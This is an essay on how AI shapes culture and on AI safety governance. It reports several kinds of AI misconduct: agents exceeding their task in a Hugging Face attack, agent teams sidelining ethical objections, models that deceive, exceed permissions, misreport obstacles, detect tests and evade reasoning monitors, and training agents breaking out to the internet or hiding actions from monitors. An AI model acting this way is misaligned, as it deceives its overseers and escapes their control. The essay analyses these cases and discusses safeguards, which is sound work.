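The board game Go has a long record of how people played before and after an AI surpassed them. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021, using a superhuman Go program to judge their quality. According to Scientific American, the quality of human play stayed fairly level for 66 years and began to rise after 2016 and 2017, when the program AlphaGo beat leading professionals. Players also made more moves that nobody had made before. Such moves had once been worse than familiar ones on average, but after AlphaGo they were associated with better play.

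Shin and colleagues say only that AI "may have prompted" players to leave their traditional strategies. A comparison of the years before and after AlphaGo can't rule out other changes in how professionals trained.

However, a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser suggests that AI can make writing less varied. Some writers received ideas from an AI before writing a short story. Readers rated their stories as more creative and better written, especially when the writers were less creative to begin with. But these stories resembled one another more than stories written without AI did.

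AI can help each writer while making their stories less varied as a group. Suppose there are 100 possible plots, and writers working alone choose evenly among them. Two stories picked at random will share a plot 1 per cent of the time. If half of the writers instead choose evenly among five plots that an AI favours, this rises to almost 6 per cent, even if all five plots are excellent. In Henrich's model, this kind of narrowing slows progress.

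The two results can be reconciled because Shin and colleagues compared moves with past moves, while Doshi and Hauser compared stories with one another. If every professional learned the same new opening from one program, the opening would count as novel when it first appeared, but the players would still become more alike. A later study of nearly 750,000 moves, which the University at Albany describes in *AI Shapes Human Decision Making in Go*, found that professionals made better decisions when they used strategies suggested by AI. This doesn't show that their styles stayed varied.

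Go also has a winner, so players soon abandon bad new moves, but stories have no such test. Shin and colleagues expect AI to encourage novel decisions only in "certain domains", and the most promising are probably those where people can quickly see what works.

Developers could try to preserve variety by adapting models to different cultures, as Leibo and colleagues suggest. Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025) warn in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture* that developers usually do this by treating a culture as a list of facts. For example, developers may check whether a model knows that Singaporeans value punctuality, or where to find the Merlion, a famous statue. To explain what such a list omits, the paper borrows an example from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, in which a twitch and a wink are the same movement of the eyelid but only the wink is meant to communicate something.

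If developers don't specify what counts as a good answer within a culture, the model's uneven training data sets the standard. Orlowski and colleagues argue, without experimental evidence, that nobody can certify a model as culturally aligned, because cultural fit exists only in particular exchanges between a model and a user. If they are right, a developer could release a hundred local versions of an assistant and still reduce cultural variety, because users might learn a stereotype of themselves from each version.

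### Norms among AI agents

AI agents can also pass habits to one another. Chassang points out in *Interactive Alignment* (2026) that the agents behind the Hugging Face attack used their message board to share mistakes as well as discoveries. An early agent misunderstood how the test would score its work, and later agents accepted its explanation. This is a simple form of cultural transmission, since the later agents inherited a belief they hadn't formed themselves.

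Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had already produced something similar on purpose in 2024. They had generations of agents play a game in which the receiver of a gift gains more than the giver loses. The highest scorers survived, and new agents learned from their strategies. Groups running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative and did better than groups running on Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o. Results also differed between runs of the same model, so one good run didn't guarantee another.

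Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli showed in 2025 that AI agents can develop shared conventions without a leader. Pairs of agents repeatedly tried to choose the same name for something, and whole groups settled on one name even though no agent could see the whole group. Some groups came to favour particular names even when agents tested alone had no preference. A small minority that never changed its choice could overturn an established convention.

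*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) tested questions on which agents have a preference, rather than the harmless choice of a name. It used nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, such as support for renewable energy or for fossil fuels. In a typical run, 50 copies of one model each held one of the two opinions. The researchers repeatedly picked an agent at random, gave it a list of what all the others supported, and asked which opinion it wanted to support.

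Two numbers were enough to describe nearly every model's choices. Let $m$ be the share of agents that hold opinion A minus the share that hold B, so that $m=0$ when the group is evenly divided and $m=-1$ when everyone holds B. The probability that the next agent chooses A is

$$P(m) = \tfrac12\left\{\tanh[\beta(m+h)] + 1\right\}.$$

The function $\tanh$ rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The number $\beta$ measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and $h$ measures how far they lean towards A or B themselves. When $h$ is positive, they lean towards A. The next table gives the chance that an agent chooses A if $\beta = 2$.

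| Agents that hold A now | Chance of choosing A, weak preference ($h=0.2$) | Chance of choosing A, stronger preference ($h=0.3$) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 12% |
| 20% | 17% | 23% |
| 30% | 31% | 40% |
| 50% | 69% | 77% |

Both groups prefer A and will move towards it from an even split. If only 20 per cent hold A at the start, the group with the stronger preference still moves towards A, because its agents choose A more than 20 per cent of the time. Agents in the group with the weak preference choose A only 17 per cent of the time, so support for A falls further, and the group can stay for a very long time with an opinion its members would not have chosen. For $\beta = 2$, this can happen whenever $h$ is between −0.27 and 0.27.

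De Marzo and colleagues found that more than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs could trap a group of agents running on Google's Gemma 3 27B in this way, compared with about 60 per cent for a small Gemini model and 30 per cent for a small ChatGPT model. When the researchers added 35 stubborn agents to a group of 50 and later removed them, the group kept the stubborn agents' view of whether to classify people by biological sex or by the gender they identify with. On energy, even 225 stubborn agents changed the group's opinion only while they were present.

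These results show that conformity can override a preference, but they do not show that the groups became dangerous. The researchers call a group misaligned when it departs from the opinion it would have reached from an even split, whether or not that opinion is a good one. The agents also had no memory, no arguments to consider and no record of their own last answers, and the researchers turned reasoning off or down to a minimum where a model allowed it. Because the agents saw only a list of other agents' choices, they may have taken copying the majority to be the task.

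Agents with more to think about also refer to what others are doing. One of the agents that knowingly went beyond their task at Hugging Face reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another saw the same kind of activity on the message board, called it clearly unethical and decided not to join in. Chassang quotes both, and the second shows that an agent can recognise a bad norm and resist it. Its refusal didn't stop the attack, though, because the other agents could carry on without it.

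### Safe parts and unsafe groups

Something similar happened when AI agents worked in organised teams. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave 12 tasks to single agents and to groups built from the same model. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, and most of the experiments used its Claude models. In ten of the tasks, the AI acted as a business consultancy on problems based on real cases of alleged corporate wrongdoing. In one, a regional bank wanted higher profits, which a real lender had once pursued through discriminatory loans.

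The other two tasks involved writing software. One program had to recommend 50 news articles and attract as many views as possible, and the fake articles in its collection tended to attract more views. The other had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one, so the program could save money by missing seriously ill patients.

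With Claude Opus 4.1, the groups served the business goal better than single agents but did worse on ethics. For the business proposals, another AI judged ethics by how well each proposal followed the principles Anthropic had published for Claude. For the software, ethics meant how much misinformation the program recommended or how many sepsis cases it missed. To check the AI judge, Shen and colleagues asked people to rate 74 of the proposals on a scale from 0 to 1. The single agents' proposals averaged 0.72 and the groups' averaged 0.38. Single agents refused more often, which raised their scores, but refusals explained only about a fifth of the gap.

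Transcripts suggest two reasons for this. Managers split the work into pieces, and an agent that only had to project revenue or search the web didn't consider whether the whole plan was decent. When agents did raise concerns, the others could easily leave them out, and did so by no longer emailing them. Review didn't reliably help either. In one run, an agent asked a colleague to approve its proposed method, which maximised misinformation. The colleague had written a more balanced method itself, but approved the proposal without mentioning the conflict.

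The gap was not inevitable. The next table shows the groups' average ethics score minus the single agents' score, using the same scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Business proposals | −0.48 | −0.05 |
| News recommendations | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.15 | −0.01 |

A newer model nearly closed the gap in two of the three settings. In the third, it improved single agents and groups by the same amount, so the gap remained. Shen and colleagues found little or no gap with two OpenAI models, but this is not very reassuring. GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores whether it worked alone or in groups, and groups running on GPT-5 Mini struggled even to send one another emails in the right format.

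Großmann cites both this experiment and the one on conformity to support his claim that alignment "does not compose", meaning that a group of aligned systems need not be aligned. Developers could also align the group, but he thinks the same problem would return when the group dealt with people, companies and governments. He acknowledges that none of the studies he cites shows that the individual agents started out perfectly aligned. The groups might have behaved badly because their members already had faults that didn't show when they worked alone.

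His claim also covers harm that no single answer would reveal. Suppose a small gang of hackers is about to give up on an unfamiliar computer system. An assistant explains how the system is built, helps them read its error logs and adapts some old code. Each answer might be acceptable by itself, but together they could make the break-in possible. AI can also overwhelm an institution just by making a legitimate action easy. A planning office that can read a few hundred objections may not cope with a hundred thousand, even if each is legal.

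Systems can also change the evidence people use to judge them. Großmann describes research on software that directs police patrols. Officers record more crime where they spend more time, and the software then sends even more officers there. If two districts had the same amount of crime but one started with slightly more recorded crime, the software could keep widening that gap, and the pattern would be misleading even if every record were accurate.

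These examples are good reasons to test groups of agents and keep watching them after release, but they don't show that a safe group is impossible. Aircraft engineers test the whole plane as well as each part, and holders of the problem view could add a similar test to their success conditions. The results with Opus 4.5 suggest that better training can help a group pass it. Such a test is much harder to specify for a whole society, because nobody can rehearse how millions of people will respond to a new system.

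### When generosity slows growth

Even a group of agents that starts out well may not stay that way if agents inherit one another's rules and some rules help their holders multiply. Chassang studies this with a model of an economy that AIs run without human control. Half of the farms grow barley, half grow hops, and each needs a partner of the other kind to make beer. Each farm sends some of its beer to people and invests the rest in expansion. Some farms close in each round, and farms that invested more are more likely to take over the vacant land, where they install their own rules.

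A farm that sends half of its beer to people has only half as much to invest as a farm that keeps everything. If everyone trades with everyone, the farms that keep everything multiply faster, and eventually people get almost nothing, even without any hostility toward them.

Generous farms can protect themselves by refusing to trade with selfish ones. Suppose that a fraction $u$ of farms are selfish and that generous farms send a fraction $s$ of their beer to people. A selfish farm now finds a willing partner with probability $u$ and invests all its beer. A generous farm finds one with probability $1-u$ and invests only $1-s$ of it. Selfish farms multiply faster if

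$$u > (1-s)(1-u).$$

If generous farms send half their beer to people, this happens as soon as more than a third of farms are selfish. The generous farms can therefore defeat a few selfish newcomers, but chance changes will sometimes push their share below two thirds. Once selfish farms have taken over, it takes a much larger run of luck to bring generosity back. By Chassang's formula, if there are only ten farms, and changes of type are very rare and equally likely in either direction, generous farms would make up about 0.2 per cent of the total over the long run.

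Chassang's remedy is for generous farms to be pragmatic. They share with people and boycott selfish farms only when they are in a large enough majority, and behave selfishly otherwise. That way, they never grow more slowly than the selfish farms. In theory, if farms change type rarely enough, such an economy spends at least half its time in a state where every farm is pragmatic and people get their share.

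Chassang also tested the idea in a simulation of 100 farms controlled by an OpenAI model called gpt-6-luna. Each run lasted 100 rounds, and there were ten runs for each set of rules. Each farm had a short written constitution that it revised after every round, and sometimes the simulation replaced one of its principles. All the farms in a run started with the same rules.

| Rules at the start | Share of beer sent to people | Beer sent to people | Beer produced |
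|---|---|---|---|
| Send people at least half | 14% | 2,371 | 17,016 |
| Also refuse partners that don't share | 22% | 3,412 | 15,787 |
| Also refuse partners that will trade with anyone | 27% | 3,472 | 13,034 |
| Use the strict rules only while sharing is common | 33% | 4,334 | 13,162 |

Farms that refused to trade stayed generous for longer, but they wasted barley and hops. Pragmatic farms produced less beer than the farms that traded freely, yet sent people almost twice as much. Sharing still declined under all four sets of rules. Under the first three, farms were sending people only about 6 per cent of their beer by the last twenty rounds. Their promises became weaker or conditional, or were replaced by useful notes about which seeds grew best, but the farms rarely decided to abandon people outright.

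The model doesn't show how quickly this would happen in reality, because Chassang replaced farms and rules at a high rate to save time and money. It also assumes that farms can read one another's constitutions and that no single producer dominates the economy. But the mechanism needs only inheritance, variation and a disadvantage to those who share. This is a serious difficulty for Hanson's hope that competition among AIs would repair cultural drift, because competition removes generosity in the model.

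The remedy also has a drawback. In a selfish economy, a pragmatic farm would behave just like a selfish farm, so people would have to trust it to start sharing again when conditions improved. Anyone who wanted a definite success condition would find it hard to check whether the farm would do so.

### Culture without human hosts

In Chassang's farms, people are an expense. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that something similar could happen to real economies, governments and cultures without any AI trying to seize power. They think these systems have served people partly because people deliberately steered them, through votes, purchases and protests. The systems also couldn't work without people, which gave them influence even when they weren't trying to steer.

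On this view, cultural ideas and practices live in human hosts. Some spread because they help their hosts, like a good recipe or a way to settle quarrels, while others spread by exploiting them, as parasites do. But even a parasitic idea needed enough living hosts to pass it on, and communities that adopted very destructive practices tended to lose out to others. Culture's dependence on people therefore limited how much harm it could do and still survive.

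AI could remove that limit if it took over creating, choosing and passing on ideas. An ideology that ruined its human followers could survive as long as AI systems kept repeating it. Kulveit and colleagues see a small early example in Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies could then adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, and people spread much of the material themselves, but the character also persisted because machines could easily reproduce it.

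They also worry that AI systems could test new ways of holding people's attention much faster than before, leaving people less time to learn how to resist each one. Societies took decades to become wary of spam, online radicalisation and addictive games.

The loss of influence might not feel like a loss. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists can use modern tools to make elaborate traditional work and reach a wide audience, although their cultures have little influence over the states they live in. Human culture could similarly flourish while most decisions and new ideas came from AI. In the worst case, people would no longer understand the culture around them or benefit from it.

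Each institution's decline could also weaken the others. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would depend less on its citizens' work, so it would have less reason to educate or listen to them. Companies could use their growing wealth to influence the law and public opinion. If people tried to defend human jobs by voting, AI systems paid for by those companies might already have shaped the debate.

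The weakest point of this argument about a possible future is its assumption that AI will replace people in nearly every role. At present, companies copy and improve AI systems largely because people pay for them, so human approval still affects what spreads. Culture's dependence on people also never did much to guarantee that it would serve them. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that ideologies have driven people to murder and genocide while relying on them completely. Still, this dependence limits the worst outcomes, and losing that limit would matter most if people's deliberate efforts to guide culture had already failed.

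### Persuasion on request

People can guide cultural change deliberately only if they can make up their own minds. The computer engineer Wei Dai has argued since at least 2018 that this ability isn't guaranteed even if AIs do what their users ask. Machine-learning systems often go wrong in situations unlike those they learned from, and Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be more reliable. An obedient AI might unintentionally put people in such unfamiliar situations. People could also ask obedient AIs to manipulate others.

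Recent experiments show how well an AI can persuade when told to. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI that tried to change their mind, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change after a chat about a neutral topic.

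| Persuader | Average shift towards the proposal, in points |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and length | about 10 |
| AI | about 13 |

The 56 elite debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, were paid to research them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various groups of humans.

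The AI's main advantage seems to have been how much it could write. It answered almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made it write like the debaters, its lead over the coached debaters vanished, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 37 at full speed. Across the human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims predicted success better than the number of accurate ones.

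A fourth experiment tested behaviour by letting people give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after a conversation. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. The researchers got the AI to do this by asking it to raise money for a good cause, without tricking it or removing its safeguards. Somebody with a worse cause could make the same kind of request.

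Most of the effect had worn off when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. The participants were online volunteers who had agreed to talk to a stranger for about 15 minutes. A campaign would struggle to get that much attention from most voters.

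An assistant that people consult every day already has their attention, and it could renew a small persuasive effect before it fades. The experiments didn't test repeated persuasion, so they don't show whether the effects would add up or people would grow resistant. Labeling messages as AI-written may not help much, since earlier research found that it didn't make them less persuasive.

Rival campaigns could use equally good AIs, which might keep public debate balanced. Cheap persuasion could also help small charities compete with rich ones. But Hackenburg and colleagues warn that even if everyone had access, the companies supplying the models could decide which positions the models can be used to argue for. A few companies could then limit the range of public debate, even with many campaigns taking part.

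### Whether people can still steer

Kulveit and colleagues provide the best reply to their own pessimism. Cultural change differs from natural selection because people can look at what they are becoming and decide to change it. They can do this through schools, criticism and rules about what platforms may promote. Parents who notice that an assistant's advice has led them to negotiate every bedtime can agree to stop asking for it. A company whose assistant has shaped a billion conversations could change it within a day if its customers or a court insisted.

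The reply is convincing as long as people can see how AI is changing culture and can discuss it somewhere AI hasn't already shaped. It is weaker if schools, newspapers and critics all rely on a few similar models. People may also approve of a change only because AI has altered their preferences.

AI might also help people think better. Professional Go players improved after they began learning from AI, and conversations full of facts could leave voters better informed. The evidence from persuasion is less encouraging so far. Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 of the elite debaters about eight hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The debaters then made 54 per cent more checkable claims, but they weren't significantly more persuasive. Go players had years to learn from AI, so the debaters might have become more persuasive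 with more time.

The people they were trying to persuade had a harder task than either group, because nobody told them afterwards which claims had been true. Their sense that a partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were inaccurate, and they were about as likely to feel they had learned a lot from false claims as from true ones. Some AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. Whether such conversations inform or mislead people therefore depends heavily on the companies that build the models, and on whether anyone outside those companies checks the models' claims.

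Chassang suggests making AI agents part of that check. People can't watch every exchange in a large population of agents, but developers could train agents to notice bad conduct in others, keep the evidence and explain it briefly to humans. This could work even if the agents' other goals changed over time. Such reporting would have been useful at Hugging Face, where at least one agent recognised that the attack was wrong. But it would also give the reporting agents considerable influence over what people believed had happened, so people would need a way to check the reports without relying on another AI's explanation.

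## Which view guides decisions better

Governments and AI companies have to decide now which models to release and what research to fund, before people agree on what AI is doing to culture. The table shows what an uncompromising supporter of each view would advise them to do. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model, alter it and usually remove its safeguards.

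| Choice | Open-ended view | Problem view |
|---|---|---|
| Release a model? | Release it, watch what happens and repair it | Withhold it until it meets a standard set beforehand |
| Publish its weights? | Usually, so that many people can test and adapt it | Not if it could do irreparable harm, because nobody can take the weights back |
| Concentrate development? | No, because rivals keep one another in check | Perhaps, because a few projects are easier to inspect and slow down |
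| What to fund? | Many kinds of research, and defences against many kinds of harm | Alignment research, and ways to test models and enforce a halt |
| When may a pause end? | Soon, on a fixed date | When developers meet the stated conditions, however long that takes |

### Which safety proposals are stasist

Toner (2025) argues in *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* that critics often wrongly accuse people who work on AI safety of hating technology or fearing every risk. Many of these people, she says, are early adopters who happily bet on a small chance of a huge payoff. She thinks Postrel's division between dynamism and stasis better explains what annoys the critics. In her view, several AI safety proposals favor stasis, though AI safety doesn't inherently do so.

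Her clearest example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis". Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn, which might contain a black ball that destroys any civilisation that draws it. He concludes that to deal with black balls in general, a society would need to watch everyone all the time. Toner also objects to the common assumption that the world would be safer with only a few leading AI projects, and to efforts to keep dangerous AI out of most people's hands. In 2023, some people pushed to make developers get a licence before training the most advanced models. Toner helped run workshops on the idea and concluded that it wasn't feasible at the time.

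She is also wary of asking people for their "theory of victory". Most of the theories she has heard involve a single project building human-level AI, and defer the question of what happens next.

Toner admits that people would probably be doomed if pure black balls existed, but she complains that safety researchers pay too little attention to the harm their remedies would do if there were none. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the urn contains a black ball. Total surveillance would do damage in all ten cases and prevent a disaster in at most one. It could still be worth having if the disaster were bad enough, but people should also weigh the harm it would do in the cases where it prevents nothing.

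Postrel does want rules, and she lists five features that suit a dynamic society. Toner matches some AI policies to them.

| Dynamist rules | Policies that Toner matches to them |
|---|---|
| Let individuals and groups act on what they know | Transparency, protection for whistleblowers, open models |
| Apply to simple, generic units that people can combine in many ways | None |
| Allow credible, understandable, lasting and enforceable commitments | Transparency, protection for whistleblowers, outside audits |
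| Protect criticism, competition and feedback | Transparency, protection for whistleblowers, open models |
| Provide a framework in which people can make more specific rules of their own | Outside audits |

A law that made whoever runs an AI agent pay for the damage it does might have the second feature, since it would apply to every agent and leave people free to design agents as they like. Toner also supports developing technologies that defend against other technologies, though she can't easily match this to the list.

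Toner concedes a lot to the problem view. She accepts that AI could cause a catastrophe, that people could use it to seize power, and that humans might gradually give up their ability to steer. She wouldn't call a world dynamic if AIs kept inventing and trading but people had no say in it. She would even make it somewhat harder to publish the weights of the most advanced models. But she says she doesn't really have solutions, and none of the policies in the table gives anyone the authority to stop a developer. If a model had escaped three times in testing, transparency would let outsiders know, but the company could still release it.

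### Building the brakes

Carlsmith thinks people need that authority, at least as an option. He calls this "building the brakes". He argues against people who admit that in some realistic situations humanity will survive only if AI development slows down, but who oppose every serious attempt to slow it. He says their plan for those situations is to die.

Carlsmith uses an example of two countries to answer the common objection that slowing down is hopeless because rivals will race ahead. One country expects a 50 per cent chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. Suppose its government values extinction at 0, a world it leads at 1, a world its rival leads at 0.5 and a shared world at 0.75. Suppose also that if both countries rush, each is equally likely to win. The country can then expect the following results.

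| | Rival waits | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Country waits | 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 |
| Country rushes | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | Average of 0.50 and 0.20 = 0.35 |

Each government does best by doing what it expects its rival to do, whether that is waiting or rushing. Governments that mistrust each other can therefore cause the race they expect. The example also depends on both governments believing in the danger, and Carlsmith acknowledges that one of them may not.

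He is more hopeful about regulation within a country. A neutral body could require a company to show that its next step was safe, while the company competed as usual in every other way. The US Federal Aviation Administration already certifies aircraft without building any. This partly answers Toner, because a regulator can refuse permission without taking charge of development. The arrangement is much harder between hostile countries, because inspectors would need to see a developer's secrets and might pass them on.

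Restraint would also weaken with time. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If the leading developer stood still, a secret project with a fraction $f$ of its computing power would catch up after

$$8\log_2(1/f)\ \text{months}.$$

That is about 27 months for a project with a tenth of the computing power and 53 months for one with a hundredth. A pause might slow this progress, and AI researchers might speed it up. Carlsmith thinks restraint could work for at least a few years but doubts it could last for decades. Ruling out every secret project would take surveillance that he finds extremely frightening. He also worries that restraint might concentrate power in one project or let authoritarian states catch up.

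Carlsmith thinks that people deciding when to end a pause should compare the benefits of another year with its harms. About 0.75 per cent of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1 per cent. Suppose a year's delay would cut the risk from superintelligence from 20 to 15 per cent, a second year would cut it to 12 per cent, and a third only to 11.5 per cent. The first two years would be worth it even if safe superintelligence would prevent all other deaths and catastrophes. The third would do people alive today more harm than good, but would still improve humanity's chance of survival.

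He therefore objects to very strict conditions, such as a formal proof of safety, that are set without considering what would be lost by waiting. He would rather set developers an achievable standard for each new level of ability.

### A line that nobody may cross

The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues for a firmer limit in Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*. He says nobody should build AI that is highly capable, general and autonomous at the same time. He would allow "Tool AI", which lacks at least one of these features. AlphaGo, for example, was highly capable but could only play Go. The makers of a tool that acts on its own would have to state its probability of failure and justify the figure.

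Aguirre would spend public money on security features in chips, provably secure software, and proofs that an AI's off-switch works. He would restrict the release of powerful models' weights. To stop a few companies from gaining too much power, he suggests publicly owned AI developers, a public fund that holds shares in AI companies, and AI assistants with a legal duty to put their users first.

An advantage of Aguirre's limit is that nobody has to decide whether alignment is solved before applying it. But capability, generality and autonomy are matters of degree, so somebody still has to decide how much is too much. An agent that only broke into computers might count as narrow and still do enormous damage, so Aguirre wants even permitted systems to be managed carefully.

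He also argues that little would be lost by waiting, because almost everyone could enjoy the benefits later. The roughly 60 million people who die each year would miss them, though nobody knows how many of those people a superintelligence could save. Aguirre wants the limit "at least for a while," until such systems could be guaranteed safe and beneficial. Like MIRI's proposed halt, the limit would become permanent if nobody could ever meet that condition.

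### The model that OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and sometimes exceeded its permissions. It was, however, better at persisting with difficult tasks. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI had to choose between making the model persistent and keeping it within its limits.

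Suppose an accountant asks such a model to check a firm's books, but the model doesn't have the password for one account. It finds the password in a colleague's old email, finishes the job and reports that it had all the access it needed. The accountant gets the work on time and has no reason to complain.

People who hold the problem view would approve of OpenAI's decision to hold the model back after it failed a test. They would also want to know what the standard was. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but press reports don't give a figure for that bar. A model can also do harm without being released, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further.

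Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of normal business, since the model wouldn't have been good for users. This fits the open-ended view, in which a company tries something, finds a fault and tries again. Some people who hold that view might have offered customers both a persistent version and a cautious one. But an accountant who chose the persistent version would also be putting a colleague's password at risk. Trial and error also depends on honest reports, and customers can't give useful feedback if the model misleads them about what it did. People who hold the open-ended view therefore have their own reason to keep a deceptive model off the market.

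OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later, on 17 November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). According to OpenAI's own safety report, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, so it still had a problem with honest reporting, one of the weaknesses that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

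### Pauses that companies end themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic also paused or delayed some of their training in 2026. In the table below, reinforcement learning means training a model by rewarding it for success.

| Company and month | What it held up | How long | What it wanted first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, with its largest planned run still on hold | Tighter security, more monitoring and, for the largest run, more evidence of alignment |
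| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days | Further safeguards |
| Anthropic, November | The start of training for its next model | At least six weeks | Better security and alignment |

OpenAI's September pause came after an agent in training got onto the internet and queried a public chatbot. Mint reports that a monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes, much faster than the 11 days OpenAI had needed in July. Staff then took about two and a half hours to stop the run. *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a rule that required them to pause a suspicious run if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Because OpenAI had published the rule in August, outsiders could see that the response appeared too slow.

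During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its training systems. Some reached the internet, partly through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. METR and Redwood Research had separately found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that the two groups had not verified this.

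On 29 September, OpenAI proposed that companies should write a safety case before they start reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough. For example, a company might argue that its agents can't reach the internet because it has disconnected their computers and hundreds of attempted break-outs have failed. The company should also state its assumptions, such as that the software separating the agents has no serious flaws. If agents escape anyway, investigators can see which assumption was wrong.

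Several senior managers at OpenAI would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the training, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The veto is a real check, but everyone who holds it works for the company. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and accepted that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. By November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could advance to each new stage, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

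Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants outsiders to have a larger role. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies with access similar to employees'. It also called for democratic governments and industry to govern the pace of AI together, and for the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls.

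In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes laws requiring risk assessments, audits and speed limits for AI that builds its own successors, but he thinks stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

These steps are modest compared with the pace of the work. In November METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic delayed only one part of its work, but even a company that stopped completely for six weeks would, at double speed, still do in a year what used to take 92 weeks.

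Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a proposal within hours of Amodei's second essay. They want an adjustable limit on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. Altman and Brockman argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if people could no longer understand it. OpenAI would measure ability partly by how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist concedes that such scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss some improvements in reasoning. The proposal also leaves open how anyone would enforce the limit.

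### How each view can mislead

The problem view can make people trust a passed test too much. Suppose half of a company's new models are safe. Safe models pass its tests 95 per cent of the time and unsafe ones 10 per cent, so a model that passes has about a 10 per cent chance of being unsafe. If unsafe models learn to recognise the tests and start passing 60 per cent of the time, that chance rises to 39 per cent. The company would see more models passing and might think its training had improved.

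The problem view can also make temporary controls permanent. An agency that would lose its power to restrict AI once alignment is solved has a reason to keep finding it unsolved. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that Amodei wrote pages on aligning AI but nothing on aligning the officials who could switch it off. As quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he also expects the largest companies to write the rules and shut out competitors. These are good reasons to let courts overrule the regulator and to make its powers expire, but they don't show that companies should regulate themselves.

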